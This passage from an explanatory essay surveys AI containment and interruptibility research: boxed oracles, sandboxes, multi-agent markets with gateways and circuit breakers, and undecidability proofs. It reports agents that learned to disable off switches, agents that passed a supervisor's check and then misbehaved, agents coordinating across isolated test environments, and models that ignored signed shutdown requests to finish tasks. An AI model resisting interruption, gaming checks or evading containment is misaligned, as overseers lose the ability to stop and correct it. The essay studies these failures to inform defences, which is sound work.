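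*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that restricting access to advanced models gains a few months at most, because openly available models soon catch up, and that governments should use that time to help hospitals, schools and power grids find and repair their weaknesses. The paper accepts that this is difficult. A restriction may need only one decision by the executive, whereas resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the United States government has struggled to provide.

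Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that promote open models and competition, but they concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared. They would pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course. Someone who thinks that outcome is likely would reasonably choose different policies.

The 2026 incidents tested the claim that existing methods are enough. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that known controls would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they don't consider the control of agents a solved problem. If they are right, the attack is evidence that a leading developer failed to apply existing knowledge, rather than that the knowledge was lacking. That failure would also be evidence against the view that ordinary incentives make developers careful.

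### Why a network may be easier to govern

Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed patchwork AGI, also support part of this view, suggesting that a system of many agents might be a "more governable substrate" than a single AGI. Engineers cannot easily follow the reasoning inside one large model, but they can record the messages between agents, assign responsibilities and add delays. For example, they could let agents that run code contact agents that hold data only through a monitored gateway. The office would then have a record of each request for supplier figures, which it wouldn't have if one model did the whole job internally.

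This advantage is limited to connections the office controls, and even a complete record of those may be misleading if agents coordinate through prices or other ordinary signals. The agents themselves are still opaque models, so governing their exchanges supplements work on the individual agents, and Tomašev and colleagues ask for both.

### Why buyers may prefer more autonomous systems

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems limited to giving advice would lose out to systems that act. Waiting for a person to carry out each recommendation is slower and more expensive. A system that can act can also choose which data to collect and which calculations to run, which makes it better even at giving advice. Some of Drexler's services already carry out plans, but the same pressure applies to the limits between services, because every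 approval step or restricted channel gives a competitor a chance to be faster.

Drexler replies that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value over a collection of services, and that competition gives organisations little reason to hand over their strategic decisions. A firm may want its accounts corrected instantly without wanting an AI to choose its goals. This argument is convincing for many businesses, but less so for someone who wants a system to make money with as little supervision as possible, because that customer is partly paying for the system to choose the strategy.

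Narayanan and Kapoor call the temptation to automate larger tasks from end to end "ever-present". They expect the resulting errors to discourage this, since poorly controlled AI makes little business sense. That deterrent is weakest when someone else bears the loss. Tomašev and colleagues describe the related problem of adverse selection, in which safety checks put an agent at a disadvantage by making it slower and more expensive. They propose safety certificates that would let safer agents charge more, though they recognise that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

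The most damaging objection to this view is that commercial pressure might lead people to combine the components, because this objection can hold even if Drexler is right that components would never combine without people.

### When reconnection helps with a limited task

A component could reconnect with another because doing so helps it finish its task, even if it has no goal of reuniting. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that in the July 2026 incident, agents working on tasks in separate environments found a way to communicate, divided the work and shared discoveries. Their evaluators had expected them to work independently.

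This weakens the argument that components with bounded goals have no stake in reconnecting. A goal with a deadline can still give an agent a reason to make contact before then. In the office, a search agent that lacks a figure for the supplier report has a reason to get it from the code runner, even if the staff have separated them. That reason lasts only as long as the task, so Drexler's limits protect better against components that regroup after their work is over than against components that combine during it.

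### What would count against this view

A single incident in an insecure test would not refute the view, because its supporters already accept that careless operators can lose control of agents. It would be stronger counter-evidence if components reconnected without anyone's help in a system in ordinary use, even though its operators had restricted each component's access, monitored the channels and used different models. Supporters would have to specify the necessary controls beforehand, or they could answer every failure by naming another control that would have stopped it.

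Drexler's argument against collusion relies on diversity among models, which can be tested more precisely by measuring how often they fail together. Suppose two critics from different developers each miss 10 per cent of deceptive plans. If their errors are independent, both should miss about 1 per cent of those plans. If both miss nearly 10 per cent, the second critic adds almost nothing, and similar results across many pairs of models would undermine his argument.

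Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that poorly controlled systems will lose customers or attract regulation. If firms kept buying such systems after repeated, well-publicised failures, and regulators did not intervene, components might still be manageable in principle, but ordinary incentives would not be enough to make people manage them.

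## The case for keeping components apart

If components need a channel to combine harmfully, the most direct precaution is to leave it out. Researchers proposed this long before anyone built agents from language models. Early proposals confined a single powerful AI to a sealed computer. Later ones extend the idea to groups of agents that must interact with each other and the outside world to be useful.

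### A question-answering AI in a box

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. The AI runs in a "box" with no network connection and no machines to control, and people decide what to do with its answers. This protection doesn't depend on the AI having good aims, because an AI with terrible aims could pursue them only through what it wrote.

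An oracle might cause harm through its written answers alone. It could persuade its readers to connect it to a network, or give them a plan with a hidden flaw. They might also come to depend on it so heavily that they stopped checking its answers. Even this narrow design is therefore hard to make safe, although a boxed oracle is still safer than the same AI with free access to the internet.

Two later designs are meant to make the answers less dangerous. A counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would read it, so it has no reason to manipulate a reader. A low-bandwidth oracle can send only a small amount of information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form about a million different messages (2²⁰), whereas a text of a thousand letters can take more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ forms. The short channel leaves little room for a persuasive argument or a useful explanation. The office could ask such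 an oracle whether a supplier had made a loss, but could not get a report from it. One wrong "yes" can still do damage if the question was whether to approve a payment.

### Containers for testing

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, had the more modest aim of a container in which researchers could test an AI whose abilities and motives they did not yet understand. They pointed out that testing whether an AI is safe to test may itself be unsafe. In their example, developers train an AI to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. The AI has no reason to distinguish the game's rules from its bugs, so it uses whatever raises the score. It has the same reason to use faults in the software around the game if they would raise the score further.

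They list six requirements for a container. The right-hand column of this table applies them to a test of the office system.

| Requirement | What it should prevent | In a test of the office system |
|---|---|---|
| No unintended channels | Internet access, or information that persists between tests | Staff empty the memory store before each run |
| Protected logs | An AI altering the record of what it did | No agent can write to the log directly |
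| Reliable checks | An AI removing or studying its tripwires, the checks that shut it down | Any attempt to open the real accounts ends the test |
| Reproducibility | Faults that appear once and that nobody can study | The same request produces the same steps again |
| Secure reset | Changes to the hardware that outlast the test | Staff restore every machine to a known state |
| Test isolation | Two tests exchanging information | Parallel copies of the system have no way to communicate |

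The office would struggle to reproduce results, because it rents its model and the provider may change the model between runs. OpenAI's evaluators failed to meet the requirement for test isolation in July 2026, when agents in separate environments made contact.

Disconnecting a computer from every network, known as an air gap, removes many channels but does not protect the logs or the hardware from an AI running on the machine. Developers may also add a connection of their own to get round a technical problem. People are another weak point. In role-playing exercises, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and persuaded people playing the gatekeeper to release him, although they stood to lose money by doing so. These informal exercises show that some people can be persuaded, but not how often trained staff would be. Babcock and colleagues concluded in 2016 that no available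 software met all six requirements, but that engineers could probably build a container by layering existing tools and adding a few new ones.

They sort containment into three types according to what it costs the developer:

- Light containment costs about as much effort as using a software library. Firewalls, virtual machines and ordinary software sandboxes belong here.
- Medium containment causes noticeable inconvenience or loss of performance. One example is preventing an AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs.
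- Heavy containment severely limits what the AI can do or how easily people can work on it. An AI might answer only a few yes-or-no questions, in shuffled order, or run in a very inaccessible data centre.

The sandbox in Anthropic's commercial agent service is light containment by this definition, and so is nearly everything the office could afford. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) expected developers in a race to refuse heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. They also found that critical flaws had been discovered in the previous two years in every major sandboxing product they examined. They proposed combining products of different kinds, so that a flaw in one would not compromise the rest, and adding tripwires that stop an AI while it is still trying to break through an inner layer.

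A technical tripwire detects changes in how the AI runs, such as a change to its own code, while a semantic tripwire detects features of its plans, such as an intention to deceive its developers. In 2017 semantic tripwires were mostly hypothetical, because nobody knew what form an advanced AI's plans would take. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Tomašev and colleagues see this as a chance to catch misbehaviour early. They add that researchers still don't know how faithfully the written reasoning matches what the model is doing. Either kind of tripwire is useless if developers switch it off after too many false alarms.

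Babcock and colleagues agreed with critics that containment is no long-term solution. They valued it because it gives researchers time to test an AI and to build in better properties, such as a reliable grasp of what people value and corrigibility, meaning that the AI helps its makers correct it or at least doesn't resist. An AI with both properties would not need a container. But a dangerous AI might behave well in the container in order to be let out. Good behaviour there is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the AI cannot tell that it is being tested, which makes containment more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out.

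### A sandbox for many agents

The sandboxes available in 2017 were not designed for an AI running on many connected machines, and Babcock and colleagues expected most of them to need considerable adaptation. A network of agents from several firms is even harder to contain, because the agents have to communicate to do their work.

Tomašev and colleagues propose letting agents trade and cooperate in a controlled market that is separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Within this larger sandbox, each agent runs in its own sandbox and can reach the market only after passing local safety checks. The design adds monitoring and legal rules outside the market because they assume no single layer will be enough. They present it as a direction for research, and many of its parts are not yet fully developed.

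A completely sealed market would be very safe but of limited use, so the outer wall has gated channels. Data comes in through approved gateways instead of direct web access, and people check consequential outputs before they take effect. In the office, the search agent would request a supplier's latest filing from the gateway, which would fetch it, try to remove any text meant to instruct the agent, and pass on the rest. If the agent tried to send a file to an unknown address, the gateway would hold it until a staff member had looked at it.

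Inside the market, firewalls divide the agents into compartments by function. Each agent registers a role, and the market limits the agent's tools and data to what that role requires. The office's document reader and search agent would be in different compartments, so they couldn't leak a contract together as long as the gateway between them carried only the company names, dates and figures that a supplier report needs. If the gateway carried free text, a contract could pass through it a paragraph at a time.

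The gateways also have to identify the agent making each request, so every agent would have a permanent digital identity that others cannot forge. This identity would be registered in a central directory and tied to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. Agents created by other agents would need one too. If the translation firm's agent passed the Japanese filing to another agent, the office could find out who owned that agent as well. The same records would help trace delegated work during a shutdown.

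Even when the owner is known, it may still be unclear who could have prevented the harm. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day exercise in which thirty experts considered this problem. One piece of work may pass through a model, an orchestrator, a search service and several outside tools, all maintained by different parties. A supervisor can oversee it only with enough information to understand it, the practical means and authority to intervene, and a procedure to follow. The office's manager might have the authority but see only the finished report, while the translation firm has the log that shows the mistake. Logs detailed enough to trace every error also record a good deal about the people whose data the agents handled, which Jenkins and colleagues treat as a separate risk.

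### Tiered circuit breakers

Compartments limit where a problem can spread. To limit how fast it grows, Tomašev and colleagues would use circuit breakers, triggered when monitors detect, for example, a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of the computing power, or agents producing new tools at an abnormal rate. A mild breach would raise the cost of each action or limit how often particular agents could call a service. A severe breach would pause all non-essential activity across the market. Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

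Suppose the office's agents normally exchange 40 messages a minute, and a fault makes the traffic double every ten seconds. After 20 seconds it reaches 160 a minute, and the first breaker slows every agent down. If that fails, traffic reaches 640 a minute after 40 seconds, and a second breaker pauses the agents responsible. If that fails too, traffic reaches 2,560 a minute after 60 seconds, and a third breaker stops everything. An employee who took two minutes to notice the problem would notice it a minute after the third breaker was due to act.

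None of these breakers would stop the contract from leaking, because a leak takes only one message. Volume-based breakers protect against cascades but do little about a single harmful act, which the gateways and roles have to prevent. Agents may also learn to stay just below a fixed limit, so Tomašev and colleagues want some limits to change over time and stay hidden from the agents, much as a company doesn't know exactly what its auditors will examine.

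### Shared services as connections

Firewalls between components don't block connections that run through something both components use. A system of 100 components has 4,950 possible direct links (100 × 99 / 2), one for each pair. If engineers block all of them but leave one memory store that every component can read and write, any component can still leave a message there for any other to find. The 100 connections between the components and the store are enough to join every pair again.

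Engineers can reduce the number of routes between components without removing the shared store by separating read access from write access. One component can influence another through the store only if the first can write to it and the second can read what the first wrote. If all 100 components can do both, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 one-way routes. If five components can only write, twenty others can only read, and the rest have no access, there are 5 × 20 = 100 routes.

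The distinction also shows which shared services matter most. The office's four agents all use one model, but calling it does not change its weights, so the agents can't leave messages for one another there. They may still make the same mistakes. If the provider kept a memory of past conversations and used it in later ones, the agents could pass messages through the model service, as they could through any other shared store.

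Routes can also form chains. In the office, the code runner might write a figure to the accounts database, the document reader might copy it into a summary, and the orchestrator might pass the summary to the search agent. The code runner and the search agent have no direct link and share no store. To find such a route, someone has to start from each component and trace everything it can write to, then everything that reads from there, and repeat until they find nothing new. This is easy for four agents but much harder when a route goes through another firm's service, because the office can't see what that service reads or writes.

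A shared store can cause trouble even without secret messages. Tomašev and colleagues describe a database from which many agents retrieve information. If one agent fills it with repetitive summaries, searches become slower and less accurate for all of them. They suggest a fee that rises with a new entry's similarity to existing ones, so an entry that is 95 per cent redundant would be expensive to add. This would discourage clutter, but the false instruction in the office's memory would incur only a small fee because it is short and unlike anything already there. Stopping it requires limits on who may write instructions and a check on what agents retrieve.

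The office could split its memory into two stores. The first would hold instructions, and only staff could write to it. The second would hold results, with a separate section for each agent that only the orchestrator could read. The agents could then influence one another only through the orchestrator, so the staff would know where to put the gate. But the orchestrator would also become the component whose failure mattered most. The market design has the same weakness on a larger scale, since every agent depends on the market's directory, gateways and monitors. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if powerful people, or a patchwork AGI, captured this infrastructure, they could disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons.

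### Whether perfect containment is possible

All of these measures leave some risk. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that this is unavoidable for a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise. They conclude that total containment is impossible in principle, because of limits on what any computer can calculate.

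Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide from a program and its input whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently that no general method can do this. To see why, suppose a program *H* always gave the right answer. Someone could write a second program that runs *H* on its own code, then runs for ever if *H* predicts that it will stop and stops if *H* predicts that it will run for ever. *H* would be wrong either way, so no such *H* can exist.

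Alfonseca and colleagues, who circulated a version of the proof in 2016, reduce the halting problem to the problem of predicting harm:

1. Suppose a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), always decides correctly whether program *R* with input *D* will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Running *T* in isolation cannot harm anyone.
3. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* ever finishes, carries out one harmful action.
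4. The new program harms people if, and only if, *T* halts on *I*.
5. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* halts. No program can reveal this for every *T* and *I*, so the checker cannot exist.

They apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program a computer can run and has at least one harmful action available. Iyad Rahwan, one of the group, explained in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that, in practice, someone waiting for the checker could not tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain a harmful AI.

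*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof of Rice's theorem, which uses much the same construction as steps 2 to 4 to reach a broader result. Under the theorem, no general method can decide whether a program has a given property of what it computes, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

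### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a checker that blocks every possible harmful program and lets every harmless one run. It does not apply to a guard that is allowed to block harmless programs too. A guard that blocked everything, for example, would never let harm through. The office's rule that no contract may leave the building works the same way. It blocks all contracts, including some that would have been harmless to send, so nobody has to predict whether sending a particular one would hurt anyone.

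Engineers can also restrict which programs they allow. If every permitted program must stop within a million steps, anyone can find out what it does with a given input by running it in isolation for that long. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no method can judge every possible AI. But they point out that people can still build an endless list of provably aligned AIs by combining a finite set of operations that they have already proved aligned. They also propose requiring every AI to finish in a finite number of steps. Their subject is alignment, meaning whether a model's outputs meet a given standard, but the same logic applies to containment. An engineer who builds a system from proven parts doesn't need a method that works on every possible system.

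The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made a similar point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which denies that the result rules out practical work on the safety of future AI.

Alfonseca and colleagues had considered and rejected the appeal to restricted programs in 2016. Engineers do prove the correctness of some software, such as programs for scheduling trains, but only by severely limiting the programs and their inputs. A superintelligence that people wanted to use against epidemics or climate change would have to take in information about the whole world, which the available methods of proof could not handle. The group acknowledged that people run billions of unproven programs every day with reasonable confidence, but doubted that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

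This is a good reason not to expect a proof that a very capable, general agent is harmless. It matters much less for separating components, because engineers can restrict the channel instead of the agent. A gateway that accepts only a company name, a date and a figure is a small program, and someone could prove that it passes nothing else, however complicated the agent behind it. The proof would depend on the agent having no other way out, which is why Babcock and colleagues put unintended channels first among their requirements. It would also not show that the figure was true or safe to act on.

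### The leakage problem

Tomašev and colleagues call the remaining difficulty the leakage problem. The market is valuable because its agents can affect the world outside, but each channel they use to do so could also let a dangerous ability out or start a chain of failures. Closing more channels makes the market safer but less useful. How much that loss matters is a separate argument, but even a firm willing to accept it has to decide which channels to keep.

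A narrow channel makes some harms much harder to cause. Suppose the gateway between the office's document reader and its search agent accepts only a company from a list of 500, a date within one year and a figure of up to six digits. That allows 500 × 365 × 1,000,000, or about 180 billion, different messages, so each message can carry only about 37 bits of information. A contract of 20,000 characters, stored at eight bits per character, contains 160,000 bits, so sending it through the gateway would take more than 4,000 messages. Compression would reduce the number to hundreds, which would still be conspicuous in an office that normally sends a few dozen.

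The same gateway does not protect against a false figure. A wrong price for a supplier's steel fits the permitted format, and if the company signs a contract based on it, the loss may be as large as if the agents had leaked a document. Narrowing the channel further would not help, because the office built it to carry prices.

People can check only so many messages. If the office sent 2,000 a day and each check took 30 seconds, checking them all would take almost 17 hours, which is more than two full-time employees' work. Tomašev and colleagues expect that consequential decisions will probably need human checks, but that these may not be enough, because a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. They recommend testing different market designs on narrow, controllable tasks before allowing anything wider. The office could start with supplier reports that nobody is allowed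 to use to make a payment. The staff would still read the reports and sooner or later act on them, as people would with the answers of an oracle in a box.

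## Learning agents that do not learn to avoid interruption

A stop button, like a sandbox, works from outside an agent. But if the agent learns from experience, that experience includes every stop, so people who keep pausing it may gradually teach it to behave in ways that make pauses rarer. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) argued in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that installing a kill switch is easy, and that the challenge is to train an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

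### What a robot learns from being stopped

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. To collect as much reward as possible over time, it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Many methods rely on a value estimate for each action, which is the total reward the system expects if it takes that action now and carries on from there. The system usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks at random to explore.

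*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or carry boxes in from outside. Its owners give a larger reward for carrying because that work matters more. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. The owners only want to keep the robot dry, but the shutdowns change its task by giving it more reason to stay inside and sort boxes.

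A made-up example shows why some learning methods have this problem and others don't. A robot has to cross a building. It earns 10 for taking the corridor and 7 for taking a detour. Half the time, staff turn the robot back at the corridor entrance, and it earns nothing for the trip.

An on-policy method such as Sarsa learns the value of the behaviour the robot actually carries out, including whatever the staff make it do. It updates the estimate for choosing the corridor using the next action the robot took. Half the time that was going forward, worth 10, and half the time it was turning back, worth 0, so the estimate falls towards 5. Once it drops below 7, the robot prefers the detour and rarely goes to the corridor, so the staff rarely have the chance to turn it back there.

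An off-policy method such as Q-learning learns the value of the best available behaviour, even while the robot is doing something else. It updates its estimates using the value of the best next action, whether or not the robot takes it. The best action at the entrance is still to go forward, so the estimate stays at 10 and the robot keeps choosing the corridor.

Both methods move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

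| Method | Target for the action just taken |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | *r* + γ × the highest estimate among the possible next actions |
| Sarsa | *r* + γ × the estimate for the next action the robot took |

Here *r* is the immediate reward and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The corridor example sets γ to 1. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to its target, one interrupted trip lowers Sarsa's estimate from 10 to 9 and leaves Q-learning's at 10.

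As a result, the Q-learning robot earns an average of 5 per trip, when it could have earned 7 by taking the detour. But it uses the corridor whenever the staff allow it to, which is what they wanted.

### The definition of safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. When someone presses the button, the robot follows a different rule, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff, and the learning method treats the resulting action as the robot's own choice. If the staff locked a door across the corridor instead, the door would be part of the robot's environment, and even Q-learning would learn to go round it.

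An agent is safely interruptible if, however people interrupt it during learning, its performance approaches the best possible for a future without interruptions. Suppose interruptions stop at time *t*. Given everything that has happened to the agent by then, including interruptions, the gap between the future reward its learned policy would collect and the reward the best possible policy would collect must shrink to zero as *t* grows. This rules out learning to seek or avoid interruptions, since either would eventually reduce the agent's reward in a world without them.

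The agent can only learn this if it keeps trying every action. If the staff turned the robot back every time, it would never discover that the corridor was worth 10. Orseau and Armstrong therefore limit the probability, θ, that pressing the button takes effect, starting it below 1 and raising it towards 1. In one schedule that meets their condition, a robot on its *n*th visit to a place explores at random with probability 1/√*n*, and θ is 1 − 1/√*n*. The chance that it explores without interruption is at least 1/√*n* × 1/√*n* = 1/*n*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which guarantees that the robot tries every action infinitely often. If the chance shrank as 1/*n*², the sum would stay below 2, and the robot might permanently stop trying some actions.

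This schedule is awkward for a safety device because one press in ten still has no effect after 100 visits, and one in a hundred after 10,000. A developer might accept that in a simulator, but not in a robot working next to people. It also conflicts with the idea that authorised people can stop a system at any point. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that the slow schedule allows for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice.

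With this schedule, Q-learning is safely interruptible. It explores enough for its estimates to approach the true values of the uninterrupted task, and the interruptions do not change those values. Sarsa fails because it learns the values of the interrupted task. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a slightly modified version, Safe Sarsa. For each update, it takes a next action from the robot's own policy and ignores the one that the interruption imposed. At the corridor entrance, that policy would usually go forward, so the estimate returns towards 10.

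They also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. With suitable changes to the agent, its average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero over time, despite repeated interruptions. They offer this as a counterexample to Omohundro's argument that a very intelligent agent would resist shutdown. The proof shows that high intelligence and learning from reward do not by themselves make resistance inevitable. However, no computer could run this agent, so the proof does not establish how agents produced by real training methods would behave.

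The definition assumes that the designers have chosen the right reward. It is about what an agent learns from interruptions, while work on corrigibility and the off-switch game (a model of when an agent would let a person switch it off) is about the agent's goals.

### Experiments in small artificial worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) contained the first well-known test of these ideas. An agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each step. On the direct route, it had a 50 per cent chance of an interruption that would hold it in place until the episode ended. A longer route let it switch the interruption off. Over a million training steps, an on-policy system called A2C learned to disable the interruption, while Rainbow, an off-policy system based on Q-learning, ignored it.

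Rainbow did so only after the researchers made a small change to its code. When the interruption overrode Rainbow's move, the change made it learn from the move that took place instead of the one it had proposed. Otherwise, Rainbow would have treated the interruption as a feature of the grid, like the locked door.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes another agent that eventually learned to disable the button people used to interrupt it during live training. The paper's remedy is to move the agent into a simulation when someone presses the button, so that the task appears to the agent to continue. This requires a simulation good enough to stand in for the real task, which would be easier to build for a grid world than for an office.

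Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that a method's safety depends on the objective that its estimates or policies satisfy once learning has settled, not on whether the method is off-policy. The earlier results had suggested that off-policy methods were safe and on-policy methods were not. Langlois and Everitt reran the off-switch test with four methods. They also used a second test, in which a flask of whisky gives the agent a small reward but makes many of its later actions random, so that it struggles to reach a larger reward.

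| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updating on its own policy's next action | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updating on the action that took place | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The second row is an on-policy method that leaves the switch alone, although individual runs fluctuated late in training. Evolution strategies try out many policies and keep those that earn the most reward, so nothing in the method makes them disregard an interruption that reduces reward. In a third test, a supervisor checked the agent's behaviour before allowing it to act, and agents trained with evolution strategies learned to pass the check and then misbehave.

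No method did well on both tests in the table. A method that ignores changes to its actions will ignore a person's intervention, but it will also ignore damage to itself. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can sometimes get both right by choosing which changes the agent treats as part of its world. In the office, designers would decide in advance that a pause by staff is an interruption and that a broken database connection is something the agents should learn from.

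### When several agents learn together

With more than one learner, an agent can learn from interruptions that happen to others. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both earn rewards for speed and get a small penalty for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, while Bob, behind him, never intervenes. Adam doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close, because he is afraid of a collision. Braking slows both cars down, so Bob's car learns to prevent it by following too closely, despite the penalty. Adam can still brake, but he no longer dares to, even when there is snow on the road.

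Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't carry over to this case, because it compares the agent with a best policy. The best policy for Bob's car depends on what Adam's car does, and two agents that keep adapting to each other may never settle down. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility in terms of each learning step. It has two conditions:

1. Even with interruptions, the agents try every combination of actions in every situation infinitely often.
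2. Given the agents' current estimates, the situation and the action an agent's estimate refers to, the probability of each possible update does not depend on how likely interruptions are.

The definition protects the learning process but does not guarantee the same final result. Interruptions can still make some situations more common than others, which may tip the group towards one pattern of behaviour if several stable ones are possible.

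#### Agents that see one another's actions

A joint-action learner observes what every agent did and keeps an estimate for each combination of actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such agents satisfy the definition if they explore enough and use a neutral learning rule, meaning one whose updates don't depend on the probability of interruption. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not. The proof works because an interruption affects the outcome only by changing an agent's action, and these learners record every agent's action.

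The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Four agents with ten actions each have 10,000 (10⁴) joint actions in every situation, and every agent needs an estimate for each one, compared with only ten estimates if it tracks just its own actions.

#### Agents that see only their own actions

A neutral rule is not enough for such agents, which are independent learners. In the proof, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if their choices match. Interruptions push the first agent towards 0 and the second towards 1, which the second agent already prefers. When the first agent plays 0, it earns a reward only if the second agent is exploring, happens to pick 0, and is not interrupted. The probability of this is (ε/2)(1 − θ), where ε is the chance of exploring and θ is the chance of interruption. If ε is 0.2, playing 0 succeeds 10 per cent of the time without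 interruptions, but only 1 per cent of the time when θ is 0.9. The value the first agent learns for playing 0 therefore depends on how often people interrupt the second.

The same thing could happen in the office. Suppose the staff train the orchestrator by rewarding good supplier reports. A report with trends calculated by the code runner earns 10, and one with the orchestrator's own rough estimates earns 7. The staff pause the code runner in half of all tasks because it can change the accounts, and a report that was waiting for it earns nothing. If the orchestrator sees only its own choices, delegating to the code runner appears to be worth 5 on average, so it starts using its own estimates instead. Nobody has interrupted the orchestrator, and the staff can still pause the code runner as easily as before, but the work has moved to a component that they don't pause.

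Q-learning does not prevent this. It protects an agent from learning about interruptions to its own actions, but the orchestrator treats a paused code runner as part of its environment and learns that delegation often fails. A joint-action learner would keep separate estimates, 10 for delegating to a working code runner and 0 for delegating to a paused one, but it would still have to choose whether to delegate before it knew if the code runner was paused. If it predicted pauses from past experience, its estimate for delegating would return to 5. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that methods that anticipate other agents' behaviour bring back the dependence on interruptions.

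#### Discarding interrupted experience

Their remedy for independent learners is to send every agent a signal after each step that indicates whether any of them was interrupted. The agents discard the steps in which an interruption occurred. With a neutral rule and enough exploration, they satisfy the definition. In the office, the orchestrator would ignore every task in which the staff had paused the code runner, so its estimate for delegating would stay at 10.

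Discarding interrupted histories can also mislead the agent. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that it was likely to introduce a bias, and the later proof avoids this only by assuming that the decision to interrupt a step does not depend on the step's outcome. Suppose the code runner earns 10 for a successful task but damages a ledger in one task out of ten, for a loss of 50, and the staff pause it only when they see this happen. Delegating is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If the office discards the interrupted tasks, the orchestrator will value delegating at 10 and choose it over making its own rough estimates, which is worth 7. The office should therefore keep the damage in the data and discard only what happened after the pause.

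The remedy also requires every owner to report interruptions. If the translation firm paused its own agent without reporting it, the office's agents would learn from the failures. El Mhamdi and colleagues also consider a malicious operator, who could interrupt one agent to teach another something harmful. The same precautions defend against this, but only if interruptions are reported honestly.

### What carries over to language models

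The proofs cover agents that keep a table of value estimates for a limited number of situations, and a large language model has no such table. After training a model to predict text, developers commonly use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards whatever earned more reward. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether methods of this kind could easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues listed policy gradient among the methods that are not safely interruptible, though they thought a simple modification might sometimes fix this. Q-learning's guarantee is therefore little evidence that today's agents are safely interruptible.

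Discarding interrupted experience carries over more easily, because a developer can leave interrupted tasks out of the training data whatever method comes next. But the model then loses evidence about the mistakes that made people intervene. Long tasks also become rarer in the data. With a 1 per cent chance of interruption at each step, about 90 per cent of ten-step tasks would remain, but only 37 per cent of hundred-step tasks. If the developer instead keeps the interrupted tasks and scores them as failures, the model may learn to avoid being stopped.

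An agent built on a language model can also adapt without any training. If the office's memory store records that reports failed whenever the staff paused the code runner, the orchestrator may read this and choose another route the next day. None of the proofs covers this kind of learning. The staff could record pauses in a log that the agents can't read, but then an agent that resumed a task might have no record of why it was half finished.

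Evidence from current models is indirect. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded tasks and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. The models could check whether a request carried a trusted operator's signature. They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on a set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate for any model on a single set was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models continued working even after confirming the signature.

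The models often gave reasons related to the task. Between 12 and 26 per cent of the non-compliant responses, depending on the set, put finishing the work first. When Kimi K3 was told that the budget was nearly spent and that it should stop, it replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This looks more like a strong habit of completing tasks than a learned aversion to interruption, although the stated reasons may not be what caused the behaviour.

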